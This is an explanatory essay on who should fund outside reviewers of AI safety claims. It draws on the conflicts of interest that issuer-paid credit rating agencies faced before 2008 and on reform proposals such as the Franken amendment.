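# Who Should Pay the Reviewers of AI Safety Claims: The Developer, an Industry Levy or the Public

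## How reviewers of AI safety claims can be paid, and why it matters

Developers of advanced AI models make claims about how safe their models are, and outside reviewers test some of those claims. These reviewers, also called auditors, evaluators or verifiers, can be nonprofit research groups, consulting firms, university teams or government institutes. The money for their work could come from the developer under review, a levy on the whole industry, taxpayers, donors or insurers. The choice matters because reviewers sometimes have to give bad news to the organisation they depend on for income.

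Who should pay the reviewers of AI safety claims became a practical question in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A month earlier, the company had acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there was no settled system for funding such work.

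Suppose a developer says that its new model cannot give serious help to someone planning a biological attack. A reviewer gets the model before release, ideally along with a version that lacks the usual refusals, since a determined attacker may get around them. The reviewer picks harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for the hard steps of an attack. One group of novices attempts them with the model and another with only a search engine. If the first group gets much further, the claim is false or at least too strong, and the developer may have to delay the release or build new safeguards, either of which could easily cost more than the review.

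The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, presents outside assessment as a way to confirm claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want reviewers to also examine the whole company, including its security and its internal use of models, using non-public information. They point out that most current outside assessments measure what a model can do rather than verify particular claims, partly because companies have phrased their claims too vaguely to check.

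### Where the money can come from

Under *issuer-pays*, the reviewed firm chooses and pays its own reviewer. The name comes from the bond market, where companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate them. Critics of the arrangement usually cite the agencies' record before the 2008 financial crisis. *Developer-pays* is the same arrangement with an AI developer as the customer. A current example is Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that the company is paying directly while saying that the money ought to come from pooled or government sources.

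A *levy* is a compulsory charge on every firm in an industry. A formula, based for instance on revenue, sets the amount regardless of how any review turns out. A *pooled fund* is money from several sources, compulsory or voluntary, held by a separate body that chooses and pays reviewers. A levy is a way to raise money and a pooled fund is a way to spend it, though people often treat the two as one idea. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) proposed a pooled fund that the industry would set up itself. Leading developers might each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and the fund would hire the assessors.

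A *public budget* pays for review out of taxes, whether government staff do the testing or the government hires someone else. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests models, has about £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. *Donor funding* comes from foundations and individuals, and donors may have ties to the industry. The backers of AVERI, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded to promote independent safety audits, include foundations, an insurance venture called the AI Underwriting Company, and current and former non-executive employees of AI developers, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

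With *insurer payment*, a company that insures a developer against damage claims pays someone to assess the risk it is taking on. Brundage and colleagues find this attractive because an insurer has a financial interest in an accurate assessment. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for making the insurance compulsory, so that insurers risk their own capital on each assessment. But an insurer has no financial interest in losses above the policy's limit. If it owes at most $1 billion, it loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $200 billion. Koivula and Tlaie favour a role for insurers, but concede that AI risks may be too global to insure the way car accidents are, and think the incentive would depend on strong liability law.

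Brundage and colleagues report that AI review organisations generally rely on a mixture of donations and payments from developers. They declined to recommend any one arrangement because there is so little evidence comparing them. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) did recommend combining public money with industry fees, after studying nine auditing regimes in fields such as aviation, telecommunications and finance. They matched types of auditor to types of risk but did not measure which regimes worked, so their recommendation rests more on analogy than on results.

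### Five powers over a reviewer

Paying a reviewer is one form of power over them. Others are choosing the reviewer, setting the fee, the scope of the work and the reviewer's access, and controlling renewal and publication. Different parties can hold these powers, so knowing who pays does not show who holds the others.

A developer that chooses its reviewer can look for a lenient one. In the bond market, the extreme case is called *ratings shopping*, in which an issuer approaches several agencies and buys only the most favourable opinion. The power to choose, reappoint or dismiss a reviewer is the *selection right*. A law could take that right away from a developer while still requiring it to pay for the review.

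The size of the fee has a less visible effect. A low fee pays for few days of testing. It can also give the reviewer a strong reason to keep the client, because a firm that bids below cost to win the work may expect to recover its loss later, once it knows the client's systems and can work faster.

The scope of a review and the access granted determine what the reviewer can find. If a developer offers one finished model for a week, with its safeguards on, an honest reviewer can report only on that model with those safeguards on. Brundage and colleagues describe individually negotiated contracts, rarely visible to the public, under which developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of a review.

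Control over renewal and publication takes effect last, when the reviewer already knows what is wrong. A developer can use control over publication to withhold a report, but control over renewal may make that unnecessary, because a reviewer who wants next year's contract may soften the findings.

Reviewers seem to worry more about these other powers than about who pays them. In September 2026, over 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about embedded evaluators, who are outside reviewers working inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. The signatories asked for full editorial control, access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged staff, no reward that depends on the findings, and publication subject only to limited and temporary redaction. On funding, they asked only for a mechanism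 to make reviewers confident that they would stay funded after an unflattering report, and did not specify who should fund them.

Researchers who classify reviewers tend not to separate the power to select a reviewer from the power to pay one. Stein and colleagues put all outsiders whom the developer selected or paid into a single class. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a finer scale that rises from self-review, through a second team in the same reporting line, to a separate organisation paid by the firm under review. Their top grade goes to a reviewer appointed and paid by another party, with enforceable rights of access. A reviewer picked by the developer but paid by an industry levy has no obvious place on that scale. Stein and colleagues' class does not distinguish this reviewer from one whom the developer both picks and pays.

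Yet a badly drafted levy would produce that kind of reviewer. For example, a government could charge every developer according to its revenue and use the proceeds to reimburse whichever reviewers the developers hire. The table compares this arrangement with ordinary developer-pays and with a levy that feeds a pooled fund.

| Power | Developer-pays | Levy, developer still hires | Levy into a separate pooled fund |
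|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies the money | The developer | All developers, by formula | All developers, by formula |
| Chooses the reviewer | The developer | The developer | The fund |
| Sets the price | The developer and reviewer, by negotiation | The developer and reviewer, by negotiation | The fund |
| Sets scope and access | The developer | The developer | The fund sets scope; access needs the developer's consent or a legal duty |
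| Controls renewal and publication | The developer | The developer | The fund |

The first and second arrangements differ only in where the money comes from, and in both the reviewer still has one customer to please. Even the pooled fund, which can pay a reviewer to examine a model, cannot by itself make the developer give the reviewer access.

Developers can also pay for reviews without choosing the reviewers. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose that developers who opt in should pay fees and that a neutral clearinghouse should assign the auditors.

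### When a reviewer reports a flaw

The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor both discovers a breach and reports it, a much-cited definition that Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng quote in *Measuring Audit Quality*. Discovery depends largely on skill, time and access. Reporting also depends on incentives, and a simple calculation shows how.

Suppose a reviewer has found a serious flaw and cares only about profit. Let V be the future profit it expects from this client, and D the amount by which reporting the flaw raises the chance of losing the client. Let q be the chance that someone later exposes a concealment, and P the loss the reviewer would then suffer through lawsuits, penalties and departing customers. On average, reporting costs the reviewer D × V and silence costs it q × P. The reviewer therefore reports if

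D × V ≤ q × P

where a tie goes to reporting. Some invented numbers show how the condition can fail. Say the client is worth V = $1.2 million in future profit, and a damaging report adds an even chance of losing it, so D = 0.5. Concealment has a 5% chance of coming to light (q = 0.05) and would then cost P = $5 million. Reporting costs $0.6 million on average against $0.25 million for silence, so silence pays, even though exposure would cost the reviewer more than four times what the client is worth.

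Now let the developer have no say in the reviewer's future assignments, which sets D to zero, and let q vary.

| Chance of exposure (q) | Average cost of silence (q × P) | Developer controls renewal (D = 0.5) | Developer has no say (D = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | Stays silent | Reports, on a tie |
| 0.05 | $0.25 million | Stays silent | Reports |
| 0.12 | $0.6 million | Reports, on a tie | Reports |
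| 0.20 | $1 million | Reports | Reports |

While the developer controls renewal, the chance of exposure has to rise from 5% to 12% before a reviewer earns more by reporting a flaw than by hiding it. Once the developer has no say, any chance of exposure above zero is enough. At exactly zero, the reviewer earns the same either way and has no financial reason to look hard for flaws. Taking the selection right away from the developer therefore protects honest reporting but doesn't give reviewers a financial reason to be more diligent.

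The condition does not include the source of the money. A levy that reimburses the developer's chosen reviewer leaves D at 0.5 and V at $1.2 million, so silence still pays better than reporting. A pooled fund does not automatically bring D to zero either. If developers sit on the fund's board and can make trouble for an unwelcome reviewer, D might be 0.2. On the same invented figures, reporting would then cost the reviewer $0.24 million and silence $0.25 million, so honest reporting would be only slightly better.

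The biggest clients do not always get the softest treatment, although DeAngelo's argument about fees seems to predict that they will. The accounting study *Does Size Matter?* (2000) tested this prediction in the individual offices of audit firms. Among companies in possible financial distress, an office's larger clients were more likely to receive a going-concern report, a formal warning that the company may not survive. In a more general sample, the larger clients also had smaller accounting accruals, estimated items that managers can use to flatter their profits. In the condition, a large client raises V, but its collapse may raise q and P by more.

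It is doubtful that the same restraint works on AI reviewers. When a company fails soon after a clean audit, it is clear which audit to re-examine. A dangerous capability, however, can go unused in a model for years, which keeps q low. Brundage and colleagues add that older auditing regimes offset the pressure to please with mandatory audits, standard contract terms and regulators, whereas AI developers still took part voluntarily as of January 2026.

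The calculation also leaves out unconscious bias and professional pride. It assumes that the reviewer knows the flaw is serious and then decides whether to report it. A reviewer may instead come to believe, without noticing any pressure, that the flaw is not so serious, and experiments in other fields provide evidence that payment can shift judgement in this way. Professional pride, on the other hand, would lead some people to report the flaw whatever they stood to gain or lose, and an organisation that employs them may find silence harder to arrange than the condition suggests.

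The people inside a reviewing organisation also have their own interests. Koivula and Tlaie mention assessors who arrive from AI companies still holding shares they cannot yet sell, and assessors who later take jobs at companies they once reviewed. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines a company offering its evaluator a job at four times his salary, halfway through the work. Bak-Coleman complains that the employment check in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, misses pending job offers. In that story the organisation's D could be zero while the evaluator's D is large.

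The evaluator in the story also fears that the company will never invite him back. This is *access dependence*, a reviewer's need for the developer's goodwill to see models, data and staff, and it can exist even when the developer pays the reviewer nothing. V could be widened to include the value of future access, but then D would stay above zero even if a fund paid the reviewer's whole salary.

The condition covers only the temptation to hide a flaw. A funder who hopes for alarming findings creates a temptation to exaggerate one. By a similar calculation, a reviewer gains by exaggerating when the extra chance of another grant, times the grant's value, exceeds the expected loss from getting caught. This is a realistic concern because much of the donated money in the field comes from people worried about catastrophe. The best-known recent criticism of that money raises the opposite concern.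 *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces many review organisations to donors in the effective altruism movement, whose giving in this area nominally targets existential risk, and argues that the whole network is too close to the AI industry.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

A distinction from company auditing makes such arguments easier to follow. A reviewer is *independent in fact* if outside interests do not influence its judgement. It is *independent in appearance* if a reasonable outsider who knew all its relationships would have no good reason to suspect that they do. A reviewer can have either without the other. An auditor might judge a sister's company fairly, but hardly anyone would accept the verdict. Another might have no visible tie to the client but still soften a report in the hope of a contract that nobody else knows about.

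METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows why a reviewer's apparent independence should be judged separately from its actual independence. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that under the rules for accountants, METR's staff would probably have to recuse themselves from reviewing Anthropic. The argument has force as a point about appearance, but it is not evidence that METR has ever distorted a finding, and METR's openness about the ties arguably counts in favour of its actual independence.

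Appearance still matters for its own sake, because outside review exists so that people who cannot inspect a model can rely on someone who has. Olson (2026) observed in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people really trust the AI industry or the safety advocates who come from deep inside it. Even a correct favourable finding will reassure nobody if its audience dismisses it, and a damning one dismissed in the same way may not stop a release.

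Regulators and developers mostly write rules about the appearance of independence, because officials can check it in contracts and share registers. Anthropic's requirements include that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a workshop report of October 2026, concerns a proposed system for scoring evaluators, who should be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Nobody can check a reviewer's judgement as directly, and the nearest substitute is to have someone else repeat the measurement and compare the results.

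## Credit ratings before 2008: agencies paid by the issuers they rated

Credit ratings are eventually tested, unlike most AI safety reviews, because a bond either pays its holders or defaults. A rating is a prediction of how likely a borrower is to repay, given as a letter grade from AAA for the safest debt down to C. Investors call grades from AAA to BBB- *investment grade* and anything lower *junk*. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch issue about 98% of all ratings, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a report by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations under Carl Levin and Tom Coburn.

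Starting in July 2007, Moody's and S&P downgraded thousands of securities backed by home loans, some of them less than a year after rating them AAA. The banks that assembled the securities had chosen and paid the agencies.

### From subscribers to issuers

In their early decades, the agencies sold ratings to investors by subscription. Business fell after the crash of 1929, which the agencies had done little to anticipate, and stayed slow for decades. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses that four-year gap to compare ratings paid for by investors with ratings paid for by issuers.

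One reason agencies switched from charging subscribers to charging issuers was that ratings were easy to copy. A rating is only a few letters long, so a subscriber could pass it on for free, and by the late 1960s photocopiers let readers share whole pages of the agencies' manuals. Many investors could therefore use ratings without paying, but an issuer that needed its own bonds rated could not. Issuers also became more willing to pay after the railway company Penn Central defaulted on its short-term debt in 1970, because investors began to want outside assurance about companies they had previously taken on trust.

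Regulation added to the demand for ratings. US bank regulators had restricted banks' holdings of low-rated bonds since the 1930s. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, tied brokers' capital requirements to ratings from agencies it recognised. A good rating therefore helped issuers sell to buyers who could not easily hold a bond without one. Both agencies had already switched to charging issuers before the 1975 rule, so the rule cannot have caused the switch, but it helps explain why issuers kept paying. By 2011, agencies that charged issuers accounted for 99% of outstanding ratings.

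### How home loans became AAA securities

To create a *residential mortgage-backed security*, an investment bank, called the arranger, pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the borrowers' payments in slices called *tranches*. When borrowers stopped paying, the lowest tranche lost money first, and each higher tranche lost nothing until the one below it had lost everything.

The arranger of a mortgage pool sent the agency a plan for the tranches and a spreadsheet with details such as each borrower's credit score and the size of each loan relative to the value of the house. An analyst fed the spreadsheet into a statistical model, which used the record of past mortgages to estimate how many loans would fail and how much each failure would cost. The model then calculated a cushion, the share of the pool that had to sit below the AAA tranche to absorb losses. In a $1 billion pool, a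 30% cushion meant that $700 million could carry an AAA rating. Each percentage point off the cushion turned another $10 million into AAA debt, which the arranger could sell on better terms.

The analyst also checked the legal documents and expected cash flows, often while negotiating details with the bank. The analyst then proposed ratings to a committee of colleagues, who voted on them. The bank could appeal if it was dissatisfied. The agency published the ratings once the bank reported that the issuer had accepted them.

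The lower tranches were harder to sell, so arrangers bought BBB tranches from many mortgage pools, combined them into a new pool and divided that into tranches as well. The result was a *collateralised debt obligation*, or CDO, and much of it could again carry an AAA rating. The agencies' CDO models used the tranches' existing ratings as inputs, without a new assessment of the underlying mortgages, so any error in the first round of ratings carried over into the second.

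A CDO's safety depended heavily on whether the tranches it held would fail together. For example, a CDO might hold ten equal BBB tranches, each with a 10% chance of becoming worthless, and have an AAA slice that loses money only if at least four of them fail. The chance of a loss on the AAA slice is about 1.3% if the tranches fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together. S&P assumed a correlation of 40 out of 100 between mortgage securities. The former head of its CDO group later told the Senate subcommittee that the figure should have been closer to 80 or 90.

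S&P generally charged between $40,000 and $135,000 to rate a mortgage security and between $30,000 and $750,000 to rate a CDO, plus fees for monitoring the rating afterwards. It had few customers for these ratings, because an arranger needed enough credit to hold billions of dollars of loans until a deal closed and a sales force that could sell every tranche, and only the larger financial firms had both. A manufacturer might want a bond rating every few years, but an investment bank's mortgage desk regularly needed ratings for new deals, so an agency that annoyed the desk risked losing the fees from many future deals.

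Losing a fee hurt because the agency did much of the work before it knew whether it would be paid. Skreta and Veldkamp (2008), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, quote Tom McGuire, a former head of Moody's, as saying that the bank usually paid only if the agency delivered the rating the bank wanted, and otherwise altered the deal or tried a competitor. In 2004 six S&P analysts worked through a Japanese national holiday on a large deal but lost it to Moody's because S&P had asked for a bigger cushion against losses. One of the analysts wrote to colleagues that they needed to address the problem before future deals.

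### What the investigators found

The Senate subcommittee reviewed hundreds of thousands of documents and held a public hearing in April 2010. Some of the emails tie lenient ratings directly to the fear of losing business. In 2005 an S&P research director wrote that the agency could have released a better mortgage model months earlier if it hadn't needed to "massage" its subprime and Alt-A figures to protect its market share. (Subprime borrowers had poor credit, and Alt-A loans required little or no paperwork.) In 2006 a UBS banker warned S&P that a tougher method would kill S&P's residential business and might force UBS to use only Moody's and Fitch.

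Banks could also influence which agency staff rated their deals. Richard Michalek, a lawyer at Moody's who examined deals closely, testified that Credit Suisse First Boston and Merrill Lynch had asked for him to be replaced, and that a team leader at Goldman Sachs later did the same while praising his thoroughness. His manager at the time corroborated his account. Another senior manager, Yuri Yoshizawa, admitted taking analysts off certain banks' deals after complaints, though she said she did so to protect the analysts from abuse. She told senators she could not remember ever banning an abusive banker instead.

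The CDO Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1 shows how hard it can be to tell pressure from ordinary work. In the spring of 2007 S&P's analysts complained that the UBS banker in charge would not cooperate, and a senior director wrote that such deals were unlikely to perform. The lowest rated tranche then failed S&P's test by a hundredth of a percentage point. After another day's work an analyst found a modelling mistake that had made the test too strict, and the tranche passed. S&P gave AAA to the top three tranches and investment grade to all but one of the rest. Within a year or so the CDO was in liquidation. The modelling mistake may have been real, but the analysts had been looking for a way to make the deal pass, and people with that aim are less likely to find mistakes that make a test too lenient.

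Nearly all the pressure in these documents concerned future business rather than the size of a fee. The banks' leverage came mainly from their ability to take the next deal to another agency. The subcommittee reported one attempt to bargain over fees and ratings together, in which Merrill Lynch accepted a higher fee from Moody's on the understanding that they would seek "some middle ground" on the ratings. Moody's replied that its analysis should be independent of fee discussions.

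The agencies also failed to correct old ratings. In 2006 both adopted models that required 30% to 40% more protection against losses on subprime loans, but both applied them only to new deals. They said that an existing pool's payment record was a better guide than a model. Several S&P managers and analysts told investigators that the real reasons were a lack of staff and fear of disrupting the market. Issuers were already paying separate fees for monitoring, so the agencies had money for the work.

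On 10 July 2007, S&P placed 612 subprime securities on watch for a downgrade and Moody's downgraded 399. On one day in January 2008, S&P took action on over 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches of all kinds in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA (Benmelech and Dlugosz, *The Credit Rating Crisis*, 2009). The Senate subcommittee published figures on how much of the original AAA debt had fallen to junk by February 2010.

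| Year of issue | Prime loans, fixed rate | Alt-A loans, fixed rate | Subprime loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 3% | 10% | 11% |
| 2005 | 39% | 73% | 53% |
| 2006 | 81% | 96% | 93% |
| 2007 | 92% | 98% | 91% |

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a panel that Congress created to explain the crisis, reached a similar conclusion in 2011. It found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded, and it called the agencies' failures essential to the wider collapse. Former employees testified that Moody's focused more on revenue and market share after it became a separate listed company in 2000. Moody's had by then been charging issuers for thirty years, which suggests that issuer payment alone does not explain the failures.

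Investigators also tend to publish the most damning emails, so although the documents prove that pressure existed and sometimes worked, they cannot show how often it changed a rating. Not everyone at the agencies felt corrupt. A few days after the first mass downgrades, S&P's head of European structured finance wrote privately that he had never seen a more ethical organisation, and that arrogance was more likely than greed to bring it down.

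### Measuring the effect on ratings

Jiang and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of who pays. They compared S&P's grades with Moody's on corporate bonds that both agencies had rated. While S&P still charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P's grades were lower. After S&P also began to charge issuers, its grades rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A stronger economy or a new regulation should have affected both agencies, so neither explains why the gap closed.

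S&P raised its grades only on bonds that promised higher fees or came from weaker borrowers, where an agency had more to gain from leniency. A general move towards Moody's standards would not obviously produce that pattern. But the comparison rests on one agency's change of policy in the 1970s, and the higher ratings weren't necessarily less accurate, since S&P may have been too harsh when investors were paying.

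*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compares the AAA tranches of 916 CDOs from 1997 to 2007 with the sizes that a leading rating agency's own model would have allowed. The actual tranches were on average 12.1% larger, according to the working paper. Factors that could have justified the adjustments, such as a skilled manager or a better legal structure, did little to explain them. Upward adjustments were largest where the model allowed the least AAA debt, and the CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. The downgrades should not have followed that pattern if the analysts had been adding useful information.

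*Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) tested whether agencies were more lenient toward more important customers, which Griffin and Tang's result does not show by itself. It compared mortgage securities from large issuers, who brought the agencies a lot of business, with similar ones from small issuers. During the boom of 2004 to 2006, buyers demanded higher yields on large issuers' tranches than on small issuers', for both AAA and lower-rated debt. The prices of the large issuers' securities later fell further. The same three economists' earlier paper, *Credit Ratings and the Evolution of the Mortgage-Backed Securities Market* (2010), found that large issuers also got AAA ratings on a greater share of each deal.

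The higher yields suggest that some buyers already distrusted the ratings. It is also harder to explain the episode entirely as an unforeseeable mistake, because an honest error about house prices should not have favoured the agencies' best customers. Large issuers may have differed from small ones in ways that the comparison missed, but the effect was concentrated in the boom, which fits favouritism better than a permanent difference between the two groups.

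Economists disagree about how the favouritism worked. In ratings shopping, issuers pick the most favourable rating while each agency keeps to its own view. In what some call catering, an agency changes its view to match a more lenient rival. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that CDO tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, which suggests that banks had shopped for the most favourable rating. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, and that an agency tended to adjust its results upwards when its competitor had used softer assumptions. The first study measured early downgrades and the second measured defaults, so both mechanisms may have been at work.

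### Why honest agencies and valuable reputations were not enough

Ratings can be too generous even if every agency is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp built a model in which each agency's estimate is right on average but contains some error. The issuer sees several estimates and publishes only the most favourable, so the ratings investors see tend to make the security look safer than it is.

The size of the distortion depends on how much the agencies disagree. Suppose a pool will lose 10% of its value, and each agency's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of *s* percentage points. The lowest of two estimates will average 10 − 0.56*s*, and the lowest of three will average 10 − 0.85*s*. With invented values for *s*, the published estimates would look like this.

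| Asset | One agency | Best of two | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, *s* = 1 | 10.0% | 9.4% | 9.2% |
| Complex, *s* = 5 | 10.0% | 7.2% | 5.8% |

In this example, a buyer of the complex asset could expect a loss little more than half the true one, even though nobody has lied. Adding a third agency increases the bias. An investor who knew how many estimates the issuer had collected could correct for the selection, but issuers had no reason to disclose the number. Skreta and Veldkamp use the model to explain why a system that began in the 1970s seemed to work for so long: issuers gained little from shopping for ratings until securities became complex enough for honest agencies to disagree. They found that having investors commission the ratings would remove the bias but might destroy the market for ratings, since investors could again wait for somebody else to pay.

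The agencies' usual defence was that no sensible firm would ruin its reputation for a fee. In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2009), Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro examined when this holds. In their model, an agency can understate risk to win business, but its reputation suffers if investors find out. Inflating ratings becomes more attractive when more investors take ratings at face value or when the agency expects less damage to its reputation. The agency is therefore more likely to understate risk in a boom, when business is plentiful and few defaults expose it. Two competing agencies also serve investors worse than a monopoly does, because the issuer can shop between them. They proposed that issuers pay before they learn the rating and that agencies disclose every rating they produce. The fee would then no longer depend on a favourable rating, and unfavourable ratings could not be hidden, but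 a bank with another deal next month could still choose a different agency.

In the model in *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009), reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than complex products. If complex products bring in most of the money, an agency with a good enough reputation will always inflate its ratings, because investors believe them and the immediate profit outweighs the later loss. Reputation can then run in cycles, in which an agency builds trust through strict ratings, exploits it with lax ones, and has to start again after a collapse. The boom years fit this description fairly well. Structured finance, which included mortgage securities and CDOs, brought in 49% of S&P's ratings revenue in 2007, up from about 36% in 2002.

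Shares in Moody's and in S&P's parent company fell by nearly 70% between January 2007 and January 2009. But before the fall, the managers who would have had to turn business away were earning well, and Moody's chief executive received more than $8 million in 2006. Investors who sued the agencies generally lost, because courts accepted that ratings were opinions protected by the constitutional right to free speech. In terms of the condition in the previous section, exposure was costly for shareholders but seemed distant and unlikely to the people who had to decide whether to report a problem.

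### How much the other explanations account for

Poor data would have misled the agencies whoever paid them. Their records of subprime lending came mostly from years after the mid-1990s, when house prices were rising and a borrower in trouble could sell or refinance. Downgrade rates also varied widely from year to year, even though issuers paid for the ratings throughout. By 2010, 3% of the AAA debt issued in 2004 and backed by prime fixed-rate loans had been downgraded to junk, compared with 92% of the same kind of debt issued in 2007. Borrowers with later loans had less time to build up equity before house prices peaked in 2006, and many of those loans were riskier to begin with.

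The adjustments that Griffin and Tang measured also cannot account for a failure on this scale. Even if the agency had kept every AAA tranche to the size its model allowed, most of the AAA debt would still have existed, and the model assumed too little correlation.

However, the agencies' ignorance was partly their own doing. Moody's bought almost no new loan data for its mortgage model between 2002 and 2006. S&P did buy data, but Frank Raiter, who ran its mortgage ratings until 2005, testified that management would not pay for enough people to analyse it. He said S&P already rated over 90% of the market, so a better model would not have added revenue. According to one analyst, seven lawyers at Moody's handled 40 to 60 CDOs a year in 1999, and about twelve handled over 600 in 2006. The agencies' operating margins averaged 53% in those years, so they could have afforded more staff. They failed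 to invest in accuracy, which is a different problem from trying to please clients. A public agency or a pooled fund might fail in the same way if nobody rewarded it for being right.

Defenders of the issuer-pays model point out that the ratings still carried information. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) notes that higher-rated mortgage securities and CDOs defaulted less often over ten years than lower-rated ones. But this is a weak test of whether ratings were inflated. If an agency had raised every rating by two steps, the order would have stayed the same, and the AAA label would still have misled anyone who took it to mean almost no risk.

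Other researchers blame the rules that made investors depend on ratings. *Rating Agencies*, by Cole and Cooley, argues that reputation can keep issuer-paid ratings sound, and that regulators' reliance on them did the damage. A bank or pension fund that needs AAA assets to satisfy a regulator may be happy with an inflated AAA rating, especially on an asset with a higher yield. *Credit Ratings and Structured Finance* (Josephson and Shapiro, 2015) shows in a formal model that rating inflation increases when such investors face stricter minimum grades. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) adds some empirical evidence. It found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, as if to suit customers who wanted more income without breaking their rules.

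These rules help explain why buyers paid for securities whose ratings some of them doubted. They do not explain why S&P's grades rose relative to Moody's in 1974, since the same regulations applied to both agencies. The rules and the payment system probably reinforced each other. Regulation created a large demand for AAA ratings, and the issuer-pays system let the sellers of securities influence which agency supplied them.

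The agencies' leniency seems to have grown with competition, so a shortage of competitors does not explain it. Moody's share of commercial mortgage deals fell from 84% in 2002 to 75% in 2003, and an executive attributed the loss to competitors who had eased their standards. In 2007 Moody's chief credit officer said that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends" and worried that issuers had begun to accept Fitch as a substitute. The SEC had for years recognised only three agencies, and this lack of rivals may explain why S&P saw no profit in a better model.

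Raiter's written testimony to the subcommittee (2010) began its list of reasons for the failure with another cause, the lack of SEC oversight. Congress gave the SEC formal power to examine the agencies only in 2006, and even then barred it from regulating their methods.

None of these studies estimates how much of the losses each cause produced. The most defensible reading is that the payment conflict biased judgements in the issuers' favour, especially for important customers, and made the agencies slow to correct ratings they had reason to doubt. That bias would probably have produced a modest number of bad ratings without a housing crash and badly wrong assumptions about correlation. Even if someone else had paid them, agencies using the same models would still have downgraded a great many AAA securities.

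### Why corporate bond ratings held up better

Companies also pay for the ratings of their own bonds, and those ratings never collapsed as the mortgage ratings did, so issuer payment alone was not enough to cause the collapse. For corporate bonds, the agencies had decades of data on defaults, and investors could form their own view of a company from its published accounts. No single manufacturer supplied much of an agency's income. A company also couldn't easily rearrange its factories and debts to barely qualify for a rating, while the arranger of a mortgage security could change the loans in the pool or the size of a tranche until the model produced the desired rating.

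Corporate ratings had some bias too. Jiang and colleagues' evidence of leniency comes from corporate bonds. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that firms with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than their finances warranted, but did not default less often. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for these firms' bonds.

AI safety reviews have more in common with ratings of mortgage securities. A few developers account for most of the demand, reviewers have little history of failures to learn from, and honest experts can disagree widely about the same model. A developer can also adjust a model or its safeguards until it passes a known test. Having developers pay would probably do less harm if reviewers had many clients and their mistakes came to light quickly, but neither condition holds yet.

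## Attempts to change who chooses and pays credit raters

In May 2010, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken under which a board, rather than the issuer, would have chosen the agency that rated structured securities such as CDOs (MinnPost, 2010). Issuers would still have paid for the ratings. Congress never enacted the plan in that form, and in 2026 issuers still choose their own raters.

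### The Franken amendment and what became of it

Under the amendment, an issuer seeking a first rating would have had to apply to a new Credit Rating Agency Board, an industry body under SEC oversight, instead of asking an agency directly. The Board would have picked an agency from those it judged qualified for that type of security. It could use a lottery, a rotation or another method, but it could not consider the issuer's preference. The chosen agency would charge the issuer a "reasonable fee". It could refuse the job if it explained why in writing, and the Board would then pick another. The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings*, issued in May 2011, reprints the amendment's full text.

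Investors' representatives would have held a majority of the Board's first seats, with at least one seat each for issuers, rating agencies and an independent member. The Board would have covered its costs by charging the agencies. Each year it would have checked each agency's ratings against how the securities performed and compared the agencies' accuracy. It could then have sent more work to those with better records.

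Issuers could still have bought extra ratings after the first one. They would have had to tell the public which rating came from the assigned agency, and passing off a later rating as the assigned one would have been illegal.

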